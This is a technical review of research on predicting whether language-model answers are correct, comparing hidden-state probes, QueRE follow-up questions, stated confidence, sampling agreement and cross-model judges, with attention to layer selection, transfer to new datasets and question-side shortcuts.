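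The choice of layer also matters. In the 36-layer model that Sarfati and colleagues studied, layers 19 to 24 gave the best ranking. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would contradict itself. On questions about obscure subjects, their probes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.697 at the first layer and 0.863 at the best one. On school maths, the AUROC for the same model first reached 0.65 at layer 11 of 28.

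Trying many layers and reporting the best result on the test questions overstates the probe's performance. If 20 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.03, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.76. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports that the best-layer probe beat stated confidence in all three domains, but part of the margin would come from selection if the researchers chose the layer using the same test questions.

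*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a more thorough design, with a separate probe for every layer at several token positions and five-fold cross-validation on 3,000 trivia questions. It also puts every entry of the hidden state on the same scale before fitting. Otherwise the penalty on large weights would most affect entries with small values, because they need large weights to influence the probe's prediction.

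### An early comparison with untrained scores

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared five kinds of predictor on eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They tested how well each kind predicted whether a statement taken from Wikipedia data was true, and whether the model would answer a short question correctly.

The probe was a small neural network that took the language model's internal state at layer 24 as input. It was trained on 54,000 statements for the true-or-false test and about 11,000 questions for the question test. The other four predictors were not trained: the average probability of the text, the model's stated confidence, the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked directly, and, in the question test only, agreement among ten sampled answers. Trained probes gave the most reliable estimates. For models trained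 to follow instructions, stated confidence and sampling agreement were workable alternatives.

On the true-or-false test, every predictor read the same statement, but the probe was trained on tens of thousands of labels and the prompt used none. The probe did better, which is useful to anyone with that many labels. The result doesn't show that hidden states contain more information about correctness than replies do.

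The false statements were also artificial, since Mahaut and colleagues made them by swapping in another object of the same type, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". A model's own mistakes are usually more plausible to it than random swaps, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble identifying their own mistakes. The question test is closer to ordinary use because the probe had to predict the model's own errors. However, the probe was given only the question, whereas sampling agreement used ten answers.

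The probe used layer 24 in all eight models, which is three-quarters of the way through Mistral 7B (32 layers) but only 40% of the way through Falcon 40B (60 layers). Choosing the layer separately for each model might have improved the probe's results further. The results are also easier to compare within a model than between models, because the measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, has a different baseline for each model. Random guessing gets a score equal to the model's share of correct answers, which ranged from 11% to 27% on the question test.

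### QueRE against hidden states

QueRE and its white-box baselines use the same labelled answers and the same kind of regression, so neither has an advantage from training. One baseline, which the paper calls RepE, uses the hidden state at the last token position. The other uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI doesn't release either for its models, so the full comparison covers only LLaMA3. The table gives QueRE's AUROC minus that of the better baseline, so a positive number means QueRE beat both.

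| Task | LLaMA3-3B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (free text) | +0.296 | +0.296 | +0.240 |
| SQuAD (free text) | +0.255 | +0.250 | +0.188 |
| HaluEval | +0.075 | +0.060 | −0.003 |
| BoolQ | −0.002 | +0.054 | +0.035 |
| WinoGrande | −0.005 | −0.063 | −0.006 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.117 | −0.057 | +0.016 |
| DHate (hate speech) | −0.162 | −0.120 | −0.210 |

QueRE beat both baselines in all six free-text comparisons, but in only five of the 15 with fixed options. Four of its ten losses were smaller than 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from a tie with 1,000 test questions. Over the 15 fixed-option comparisons, the hidden-state baseline averaged 0.77 and QueRE 0.74. The claim that replies can often beat internal states is therefore fair for free text on these models, but not in general.

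The paper does not say whether the "last token position" belongs to the question or to the answer. The results are consistent with it belonging to the question. With fixed options, the state just before the answer determines which option the model picks, so a classifier that uses only that state misses little. With free text, that state determines only the first token of the answer, so the classifier has to predict whether the answer is correct without having the full answer as input. QueRE always uses the whole answer. In the six free-text comparisons, even its single question about whether the answer was correct scored at least 0.78 on its own, while neither baseline scored above 0.72.

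Too few labels could also have hurt the hidden-state baseline. LLaMA3-70B's hidden state has 8,192 entries, so with 1,000 labelled answers the regression had more weights than examples. But this baseline did slightly better on free text with the 70B model than with the smaller ones, which had more labels and shorter hidden states. A shortage of labels is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

Some results suggest that the baselines needed more tuning. Sam and colleagues also tried small neural networks in place of the regression, and eight of the 28 white-box networks had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, probably because training failed and each network gave every answer the same score. One of the eight used LLaMA3-70B's hidden states on CommonsenseQA, where regression had reached 0.948.

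Even a perfectly tuned baseline would leave open what QueRE's advantage on free text means, because its features are themselves readings of a hidden state. After the model has read a follow-up question, the odds of "yes" against "no" are given by

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = (u_yes − u_no) · h

where h is the final hidden state at the last token of the follow-up prompt, after the model's usual rescaling, and u_yes and u_no are the fixed vectors it uses to score the two words. A probe on h could copy this score exactly by using u_yes − u_no as its weights. So a white-box predictor given the same follow-up prompts would have at least as much information as QueRE. The free-text results suggest that asking the questions makes the information easier for a small classifier to find, not that it is missing from the hidden states.

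The hate-speech results raise a different doubt. For LLaMA3-70B, both white-box baselines had an AUROC of 1.0000 on 1,000 messages. A classifier with enough labels may learn to recognise hate speech, which is enough to predict when the model is right if the model gives the same verdict on most messages. The classifier would then be labelling the messages itself rather than measuring the model's confidence. Even so, a perfect score is suspicious on a task where people often disagree about the labels.

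QueRE's small number of features gives it stronger guarantees in some cases. Sam and colleagues calculated lower bounds, which hold with 99% probability, on each predictor's accuracy on new questions from the same source. On a balanced version of SQuAD with LLaMA3-8B, the bound was 0.81 for QueRE, against 0.60 and 0.57 for the white-box baselines. On BoolQ with LLaMA3-70B, it was 0.56 for both baselines and 0.52 for QueRE, which is hardly better than the 0.50 that guessing would achieve.

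### Stated confidence, probes and sampling on the same questions

Studies often treat stated confidence as a single quantity. Ghosh and colleagues tested this assumption before comparing stated confidence with a probe. In their preregistered audit, five Qwen2.5 models each answered 500 questions from each of six sets of factual and maths problems. The researchers asked the models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0.

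If the formats measured the same thing, answers that scored high on one should have scored high on the others. Ghosh and colleagues had required rank correlations of at least 0.60, but they found 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and the choice to pass, and 0.25 between labels and the choice to pass.

Part of the problem is a ceiling effect, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, and scores that vary so little can't correlate strongly with anything. But the models also passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90. At 90% confidence, answering gains 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 points on average, so a model that acted on its stated confidence would have answered all of them. When a study reports that a probe beat stated confidence, the result may therefore hold only for the format in which the study asked for confidence.

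Ghosh and colleagues also scored a probe on the 842 questions they used to compare stated confidence with sampling agreement. They measured stated confidence with the five-label version and recalibrated every score on labelled answers.

| Score | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

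The probe's ECE was almost as low as that of stated confidence, and its resolution was clearly higher. Resolution can't exceed the uncertainty term, which is about 0.202 on these questions. Stated confidence reached 16% of that maximum, the probe reached 25%, and sampling agreement reached 31%.

Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict self-disagreement, not correctness. For each question they sampled ten answers, calculated the semantic entropy, and labelled the question "inconsistent" if its entropy was above the median for that model and question set. The probe predicted this label from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any answer. It was therefore approximating sampling agreement, and sampling itself unsurprisingly did better, using about ten times the computation. A probe that was trained to predict correctness and that read the answer as well might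 have done better than both.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probes with a classifier that saw only how often each word appeared in the question. At the first layer where each probe reached an AUROC of 0.65, it failed to beat this classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including nine of the 11 on factual questions. Much of what an early-layer probe detects on factual questions may therefore be the topic or wording. At the best layer, the probes' advantage in AUROC averaged about 0.07 on factual questions and 0.15 on maths. These averages overstate the probes' advantage because they include only the combinations in which some layer beat the word-count classifier.

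### Forecasts of news events

Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe against the stated confidence of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built on Qwen3-8B and trained to forecast. The model reads news articles, reasons at length, and ends with a short answer and a probability that the answer is right. The probe reads layer 21 late in the reasoning. The researchers then repeated the test on two general-purpose GLM models, training those probes on 11,835 labelled responses.

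| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecasting model, the probe and the stated probability ranked answers equally well, but the probe was better calibrated. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. Recalibration could remove this overconfidence. Since only the probe was trained on labels in this comparison, its lower ECE is weak evidence that the internal state contains information that the stated probability lacks.

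In a separate test on competition maths, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a version of Qwen3-8B that had been trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for token probability, the best of the other methods.

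The GLM results are stronger evidence for the probe, because a recalibration curve could not have closed a gap of 0.09 or 0.10 in AUROC. But the probes read the model's reasoning, which sometimes already contained its answer or a probability. After the researchers removed those responses, the probe's advantage was 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 on GLM-4.7-Flash, where only 423 responses were left and the interval just included zero. The probe had no ranking advantage on the forecasting model, perhaps because training had brought more of the available information into that model's stated probability.

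Probe position mattered little on the forecasting model. Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. One likely reason is that the model's accuracy depended heavily on whether the articles mentioned the correct answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Assuming accuracies of 90% and 30% in the two groups and 37% overall, a predictor based only on whether the articles mentioned the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.63. This would account for roughly half of the probes' advantage over guessing.

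### Where the results agree and where they clash

The studies' designs differ enough to explain most of their disagreements. The table includes Tran's trivia test on Qwen2.5-7B, in which P(True) and a probe were about equally good at ranking the model's first answers.

| Study | Text-based predictor | What the probe reads | Which side has labels | Better at ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahaut and colleagues | One score | The same statement or question | Probe | Probe |
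| Sam and colleagues, free text | About 50 replies after the answer | Last token, position unclear | Both | Replies |
| Sam and colleagues, fixed options | The same, plus option probabilities | Last token, position unclear | Both | Varies by task |
| Ghosh and colleagues | One of five labels | Question only | Both, for recalibration; the probe also learned self-disagreement | Probe |
| Sarfati and colleagues, forecasting model | Stated probability | Articles, question and reasoning | Probe | Equal |
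| Tran, first answers | P(True) | Question and answer | Probe | Equal |

In these studies, the model's written confidence, whether a number or a label, never ranked first answers clearly better than a probe did, and it matched the probe only on the model trained for forecasting. In Tran's study, stated confidence did far worse than both the probe and P(True) on the same answers, even though P(True) also comes from asking the model a question. So the weakness seems to come more from having the model write its confidence than from using its outputs at all.

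Sam and colleagues (QueRE) and Mahaut and colleagues tested different things, although their results appear to contradict each other. Mahaut and colleagues gave labels only to the probe, which would favour internal states. Sam and colleagues gave labels to both methods, but their hidden-state baseline may not have seen the answer. Tran's result is closer to a fair test of P(True), because both predictors had access to the answer and the probe's labels gave it no advantage, but it covers only 195 questions and one model.

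The studies also seem to disagree about calibration. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, but in the study by Sarfati and colleagues, the forecasting model's stated confidence had about twice the probe's ECE. Both results could hold for the same model, because Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated every score, which pulled stated confidence towards the average accuracy, while Sarfati and colleagues used the model's stated probabilities unchanged.

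None of these studies trains a probe and a QueRE-style classifier on the same labelled answers, with the probe reading the exact answer tokens at a layer chosen on separate data. A third classifier could read the hidden state after each follow-up question. If it did no better than QueRE, the yes/no probabilities would already capture most of the useful information in those hidden states. If the probe on the answer tokens matched both, anyone with access to the model's internals would not need the follow-up questions.

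## Whether the predictors carry over to new datasets and models

Researchers train a predictor on labelled answers, but its users will apply it to unlabelled ones. Those may be answers to new questions from the same dataset, answers to questions from a different dataset, or answers from a different model. Most of the QueRE and probe scores in the previous sections come from new questions from the same dataset. A company that trains a predictor on a public benchmark and then uses it on its customers' questions needs it to work on a new dataset, and also on a new model each time the company replaces its model.

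### New questions from the same dataset

The test questions can't be copies or near-copies of the training questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes this problem in earlier work on the same model. The data contained several examples made from each source item, so a random split put near-copies of some training examples in the test data, which inflated the results. Splitting by question removed the problem.

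Sam and colleagues derive their accuracy guarantees for new questions from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. For a linear classifier with weights w, fitted on n labelled answers, it is

error on new answers ≤ error on training answers + √[(‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / (n − 1)]

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and δ, set to 0.01, is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Both errors are averages over classifiers whose weights equal w plus random noise of variance σ². Increasing σ² shrinks the term under the root but makes the noisy classifiers less accurate on the training answers.

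Suppose the noisy classifiers get 12% of the training answers wrong on average, the squared weights add up to 40, and σ² is 1. With 5,000 training answers, the root is √[(10 + 13.1 + 10)/4,999] = 0.081, so the error on new answers is at most 20.1% and the guaranteed accuracy is 79.9%. With 1,000 training answers, the guaranteed accuracy drops to 70.2%. If the squared weights added up to 400, it would be only 72.3% even with 5,000 training answers.

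On Natural Questions, QueRE's published lower bound on accuracy is 0.74 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.65 for LLaMA3-70B, which had fewer labelled answers. The bounds for the two white-box baselines were 0.45 to 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Having few features helps because noise with standard deviation σ in each weight produces noise in the score with standard deviation σ times the Euclidean length of the feature vector. About 50 features between 0 and 1 have a length of at most about 7, but a hidden state has thousands of entries, so noise in the weights can easily be larger than the score.

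The guarantee also requires the features to be independent of the labelled data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails if the language model was trained on the benchmark. SQuAD dates from 2016 and Natural Questions from 2019, so LLaMA3 may well have been trained on both.

The bound doesn't cover a change of dataset, because the proof assumes that the training answers and the new answers are random samples from the same population. When the new answers come from a different population, the general result adds the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the features always reveal which dataset an answer came from, that distance is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing because it allows an error of more than 100%.

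### QueRE on a new dataset and a new model

Sam and colleagues fitted QueRE on one dataset or model and tested it on another without refitting. The two tests across datasets use LLaMA3-70B, and the two across models use SQuAD. The "no transfer" column in the table gives QueRE's AUROC when they fitted and tested it on the same dataset and model.

| Fitted on → tested on | QueRE, no transfer | QueRE, transferred | "Do you think your answer is correct?" alone | Hidden-state baseline, transferred |
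|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → Natural Questions | 0.953 | 0.896 | 0.798 | 0.490 |
| Natural Questions → SQuAD | 0.894 | 0.793 | 0.782 | 0.497 |
| LLaMA3-3B → 8B | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.793 | – |
| LLaMA3-8B → 70B | 0.894 | 0.830 | 0.782 | – |

QueRE kept most of its AUROC in all four tests, but a fairer measure is its remaining advantage over the single question, which loses nothing in transfer because it has no fitted weights. When QueRE was fitted on SQuAD and used on Natural Questions, that advantage fell from 0.155 to 0.099. In the other direction it fell from 0.113 to 0.012, and an advantage that small could easily be noise with 1,000 test answers. The 1,000 labels and the other follow-up questions therefore added almost nothing when QueRE was moved from Natural Questions to SQuAD.

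The hidden-state baseline fell to chance, but this is weak evidence about hidden states in general. Its AUROC was only about 0.71 before any transfer, and its input may not have included the model's full answer.

The comparison with sampling agreement is unreliable. Sampling agreement has an AUROC of 0.8328 on Natural Questions and 0.7532 on SQuAD in the transfer results, but 0.6291 and 0.5280 in the main results for the same model. The two higher values match, to four decimals, those the paper lists as "log probs" in a test with small neural networks, so they may belong to a different baseline. QueRE's transferred score is higher whichever values are correct.

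QueRE transfers between models more easily than a probe does because its features mean the same thing in every model. For example, the weight on "Are you sure?" always multiplies the probability that the model answers "yes" to that question. The entries of a hidden state don't have a shared meaning across models, and the hidden states of LLaMA3-8B and 70B have different numbers of entries.

Still, the replies differ enough to show which size of LLaMA3 produced them, so a predictor fitted on one size receives systematically different inputs from another. If every feature vector z shifts by the same amount d, the linear score becomes

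w·(z + d) + b = (w·z + b) + w·d

The extra term w·d is the same for every answer, so it leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. But it shifts every probability, which could harm the calibration and make a chosen threshold unsuitable. Sam and colleagues report no calibration results for the transferred predictors.

The transfer tests are also fairly easy. Both datasets ask for short factual answers, and the models all belong to one family. No test changes the dataset and the model together, or transfers a predictor from LLaMA3 to a GPT model. If QueRE succeeds on these datasets partly by recognising badly formatted answers that the grader rejects, that ability could transfer too, since string matching decides the labels in both.

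### Probes on new subjects

Probe studies have often reported good results without testing this kind of transfer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) places Orgad and colleagues' 2024 study among studies that report accuracies of 80% to 90%. Kazei argues that high accuracy alone doesn't show that a hidden state contains knowledge about the answer. The probe might be picking up features of the question.

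Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how far a probe fitted on trivia carries over. They used six open models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and read the hidden state h at the last token of the question. Their probe has no weights to optimise. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model got right (μ₁) and those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference as a direction, w = μ₁ − μ₀. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

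score = (h − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2) · w / ‖w‖

They chose the layer using 10,000 separate trivia questions, so the other datasets did not affect the choice. One comparison method was a classifier that received only an embedding of the question, a vector of 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI model. The other was the confidence each model stated. This table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged here over the six models.

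| Test questions | Probe | Question embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same dataset) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the embedding classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, even though its only information about the model came from the training labels. A test on trivia alone would have suggested that the hidden state was no better than the text of the question. On the birth-year, city and arithmetic questions, the probe was clearly better, which is good evidence that it used information the embedding lacked.

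The averages hide some exceptions. For Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence was better than the probe on arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the embedding classifier was better on Olympic medals (0.622 against 0.586).

The factual probe did well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed on GSM8K, where its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. These results therefore don't show that factual probes fail on mathematics in general. Training on more trivia questions did not help with GSM8K, where the probe stayed near chance at every training size. Its performance on trivia stopped improving at about 2,560 examples.

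One reason may be that a word problem takes several steps, and the model has done none of them when the probe reads its state. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems. That is low for some of these models and suggests that they often answered without writing out their reasoning. If so, the labels partly measure whether a problem is short enough to solve without writing out the steps.

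Probes trained on GSM8K itself did predict success there, so the hidden states contained useful information along some other direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions learned from their smaller datasets, except for cities and notable people, were mostly at right angles to one another, which means that moving along one does not change the score on another. The researchers take this as a sign that some of the directions reflect cues specific to one dataset.

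A probe could transfer between factual datasets because it detects a cue they share, such as how famous the subject is. Among the right answers about notable people, the highest probe scores for Mistral 7B went to the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A probe that detected fame would work for people, cities and trivia, and would be useful, but it would identify easy questions rather than right answers.

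### Learning what hard questions look like

This is the main suspected reason that trained predictors fail on new data, and the effect can be strong. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are about science, where a model gets 80% right, and half are about history, where it gets 40% right. A predictor that gives every science answer the same high score and every history answer the same low score has an AUROC of 0.71, even though it scores right and wrong history answers identically. On a dataset where the model is equally good at both subjects, the predictor's AUROC would be 0.5, and if the accuracies were reversed, it would be 0.29.

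Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such cues predict correctness on real datasets. They used a classifier to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer a question correctly. Its input was the question as encoded by a sentence-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many of the facts. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

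They describe three causes. Models are better at some subjects than others. Questions with two options are easier to get right by luck. Some questions have several right answers but the dataset lists only one, so a grader may mark a correct reply wrong. For example, the dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field. A predictor can learn which kinds of question have this problem without detecting any error by the model.

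Seo and colleagues then split ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, so that the training and test questions covered different subjects. They compared the question-only classifier with a probe, a three-layer neural network. They also told the model to answer in one word and tested the probability of the first answer token as a score, which required almost no fitting.

| AUROC on ParaRel, LLaMA-3-8B | Same subjects | Different subjects |
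|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| First-token probability, one-word answer | 0.692 | 0.731 |

The probe did much better than token probability when the training and test subjects matched, but worse on new subjects. The same happened with LLaMA-3-70B, where the probe fell from 0.899 to 0.687 on new subjects, below token probability at 0.745. Removing two-option questions had a similar effect on HotpotQA, where the 8B model's probe fell from 0.806 to 0.732.

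Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's and treat the difference as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On ParaRel, this difference rises from 0.06 to 0.13 when the subjects change. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the probe used more information about the model. An AUROC can't be split into additive parts, and a probe has less room to improve on a baseline of 0.826 than on one of 0.576. The difference also depends on how much the small embedding model can extract from a question. A better test would compare a classifier given only the question features with one given the same features plus the hidden state.

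Kazei compared probes with the strongest of four question-only classifiers. The simplest classifier counted words, as in Ghosh and colleagues' audit. The one with the most information also received the subject and a label for whether the question was well known, obscure or about events after the model's training data ended. On a new set of 784 questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers. The probe was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about events before the training data ended, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions among them. All three differences were within the variation between test folds.

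Other models gave a very different result. On evenly balanced samples of right and wrong answers, Llama 3.2 3B's probe beat the best question-only classifier by 25 points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA. Part of this margin came from detecting that the model was about to refuse, but the probe still led by 21 and 18 points when refusals were excluded. Qwen3-1.7B's margins on the same datasets were only 4 and 10 points. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, larger than the Llama model, had a margin of only 6 points on PopQA, so model size does not explain the gap. Kazei suggests that the gap may come from Llama's training to refuse questions it tends to get wrong, but did not test this.

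How well the probes transferred to new datasets varied by model. Kazei fitted a probe on each of the three datasets and applied it unchanged to the other two. The baseline was the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. Llama's probes beat it by an average of 18.9 points on the dataset they were fitted on and 15.2 points on the others, so they kept 81% of their advantage. Gemma 2 2B's probes had the largest advantage on the dataset they were fitted on, but on new datasets both they and Qwen's probes did worse than the baseline. Accuracy is a stricter test than AUROC, because a probe can still rank answers well after its scores have shifted to the wrong side of the threshold. Such shifts may explain some of Gemma's and Qwen's failures.

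*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* adds the hidden state to a baseline directly. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs the same layers four times for each token. It answered 1,164 artificial logic questions, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Adding the hidden states to the probabilities of those tokens raised AUROC by 0.153. Adding six facts about the question to the baseline, including its length and the number of steps in the proof, brought the baseline to 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states alone (0.683). The expanded baseline and the hidden states together reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

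The probe still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, scoring the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the useful information was also visible in the text. Much of that information was about how early the answer came in the response. The wrong answer came earlier in most pairs, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest, which is no better than chance. The same test was inconclusive on GSM8K (53%) and on a sibling model (57%).

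### What a transfer test has to include

Researchers should compare a transferred predictor with a question-only classifier trained on the same source data and applied to the new dataset in the same way, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. This baseline has the same opportunity to learn about question difficulty. QueRE's transfer tests did not include one. Because QueRE also uses the answer, it should be compared with a second baseline that receives the answer's text and length as well.

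The question features must also keep their influence when researchers combine them with a hidden state. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports an easily repeated mistake in its earlier versions, which compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of simple features. In one dataset, this left the simple features with about 0.01% of the weight. The combined predictor behaved as if they were absent, so the apparent gain from adding hidden states was a comparison between a predictor based on hidden states and one based on simple features. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the simple features afterwards fixes this.

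Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is the most direct check, but it requires questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and easy datasets have few of these. In the looped-model study, only 93 of the 2,000 GSM8K problems provided a usable pair of right and wrong answers.

The choice of datasets matters as much as the baselines. Two sets of trivia questions may share the same obscure subjects and grading faults, so a predictor that relies on a shortcut in one can still do well on the other. Training on trivia and testing on worked mathematics, or holding out whole subjects as Seo and colleagues did, makes that less likely. The researchers should choose the layer and threshold using only the source data and report calibration on the target data before any adjustment, because a user without labels for the target data could not make that adjustment.

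A small embedding model captures only part of the information in a question. It may not encode that one footballer is famous and another obscure, while a large language model probably does. A stricter control would use a second language model to predict whether the first will answer correctly. Correctness models extend this idea by training on the answers of many models.

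## Letting a different model predict the answer's correctness

A model can score its own answer well without using any information about itself. If it gives low confidence to the answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may only be applying a fact that any other model could apply to the same text. To test whether a model's report draws on information that only it has, researchers ask a different model to predict whether the answer is correct. If the report does draw on such information, the model should predict its own correctness better than an equally able model that reads the same text. The amount by which it does better is its self-prediction advantage.

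### What the outsider lacks

A model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text, so rereading its answer produces the same states as writing it did. A different model can read the same text but has different weights. Any information that only the answering model has must therefore come from its weights, for example from how firmly it has stored a fact.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) applied this test to behaviour in general. The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own output for a given prompt, such as whether it would be an even number or what its second character would be. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Neither model could write out its reasoning before replying. On new datasets, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour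 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions followed the new behaviour. The method failed on longer outputs such as stories, and the skill did not carry over to related tasks.

Later studies of predicting models' behaviour have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found no similar advantage when twelve models predicted how often they would do things like give in to pushback. Even when the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with what they did at 0.24, compared with 0.28 for their predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

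Correctness is harder to predict than behaviour, because a model could predict exactly what it will answer and still be unable to tell whether that answer is true. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that studies of correctness often confuse self-knowledge with knowledge of the subject. A different model that is better at chemistry will be better at spotting chemistry mistakes, no matter which model made them.

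The "equally able" condition is therefore hard to meet. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two differ. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the other model should get no more computation than the model it is predicting.

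A partial remedy is to have two models, A and B, predict both themselves and each other. If s(X, Y) is the AUROC of model X when it predicts the correctness of model Y, the average self-prediction advantage is

½ [s(A, A) − s(B, A)] + ½ [s(B, B) − s(A, B)]

If B is simply the better judge, the first bracket falls and the second rises by about the same amount, so B's advantage roughly cancels out.

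### Language models trained to judge each other

Xiao and colleagues ran this comparison on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The models wrote free-form responses, and a judge model marked them against the reference answers. The researchers then fine-tuned a predictor on roughly 10,000 marked responses from one target model and tested it on about 3,500 others. The predictor's output is a trained version of P(True) when it is given the response, and of P(IK) when it is given only the question.

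The closest match is between Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same number of layers and equally long hidden states.

| Predictor | Whose answers | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
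| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%, which show no advantage for Llama in predicting its own correctness from the question alone. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate. The AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.753 are better evidence that both predictors learned something useful and that they learned a similar amount.

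The formula above gives a self-prediction advantage from the question alone of ½(−0.006 + 0.031), or about 0.01. The advantage is 0.009 for Llama3.1-8B paired with Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.005 for Qwen3-8B paired with Qwen2.5-7B. All three are positive but no larger than the noise between runs. For example, Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict itself had an AUROC of 0.719 in one set of runs and 0.730 in another.

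When the response is visible, the advantage becomes slightly negative, at −0.02 for the large pair and −0.01 for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama's responses much better than Llama did, and better than it judged its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute its lead over Llama to its greater knowledge of the subjects. Another likely reason is that models have trouble recognizing their own mistakes, while another model may recognize them more easily.

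A larger model can also predict correctness better than a smaller one from the same family. After training, Gemma3-4B predicted whether its own responses were correct with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma3-27B predicted whether Gemma3-4B's responses were correct with 83.1% accuracy.

### The same test without training

Fine-tuning might have overwritten whatever self-knowledge the models had. To check, Xiao and colleagues had five models without fine-tuning judge their own and one another's responses. Each column of the table is a predictor, and each row is the model whose responses it judged. The AUROCs for self-prediction are in bold.

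| Whose answers | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
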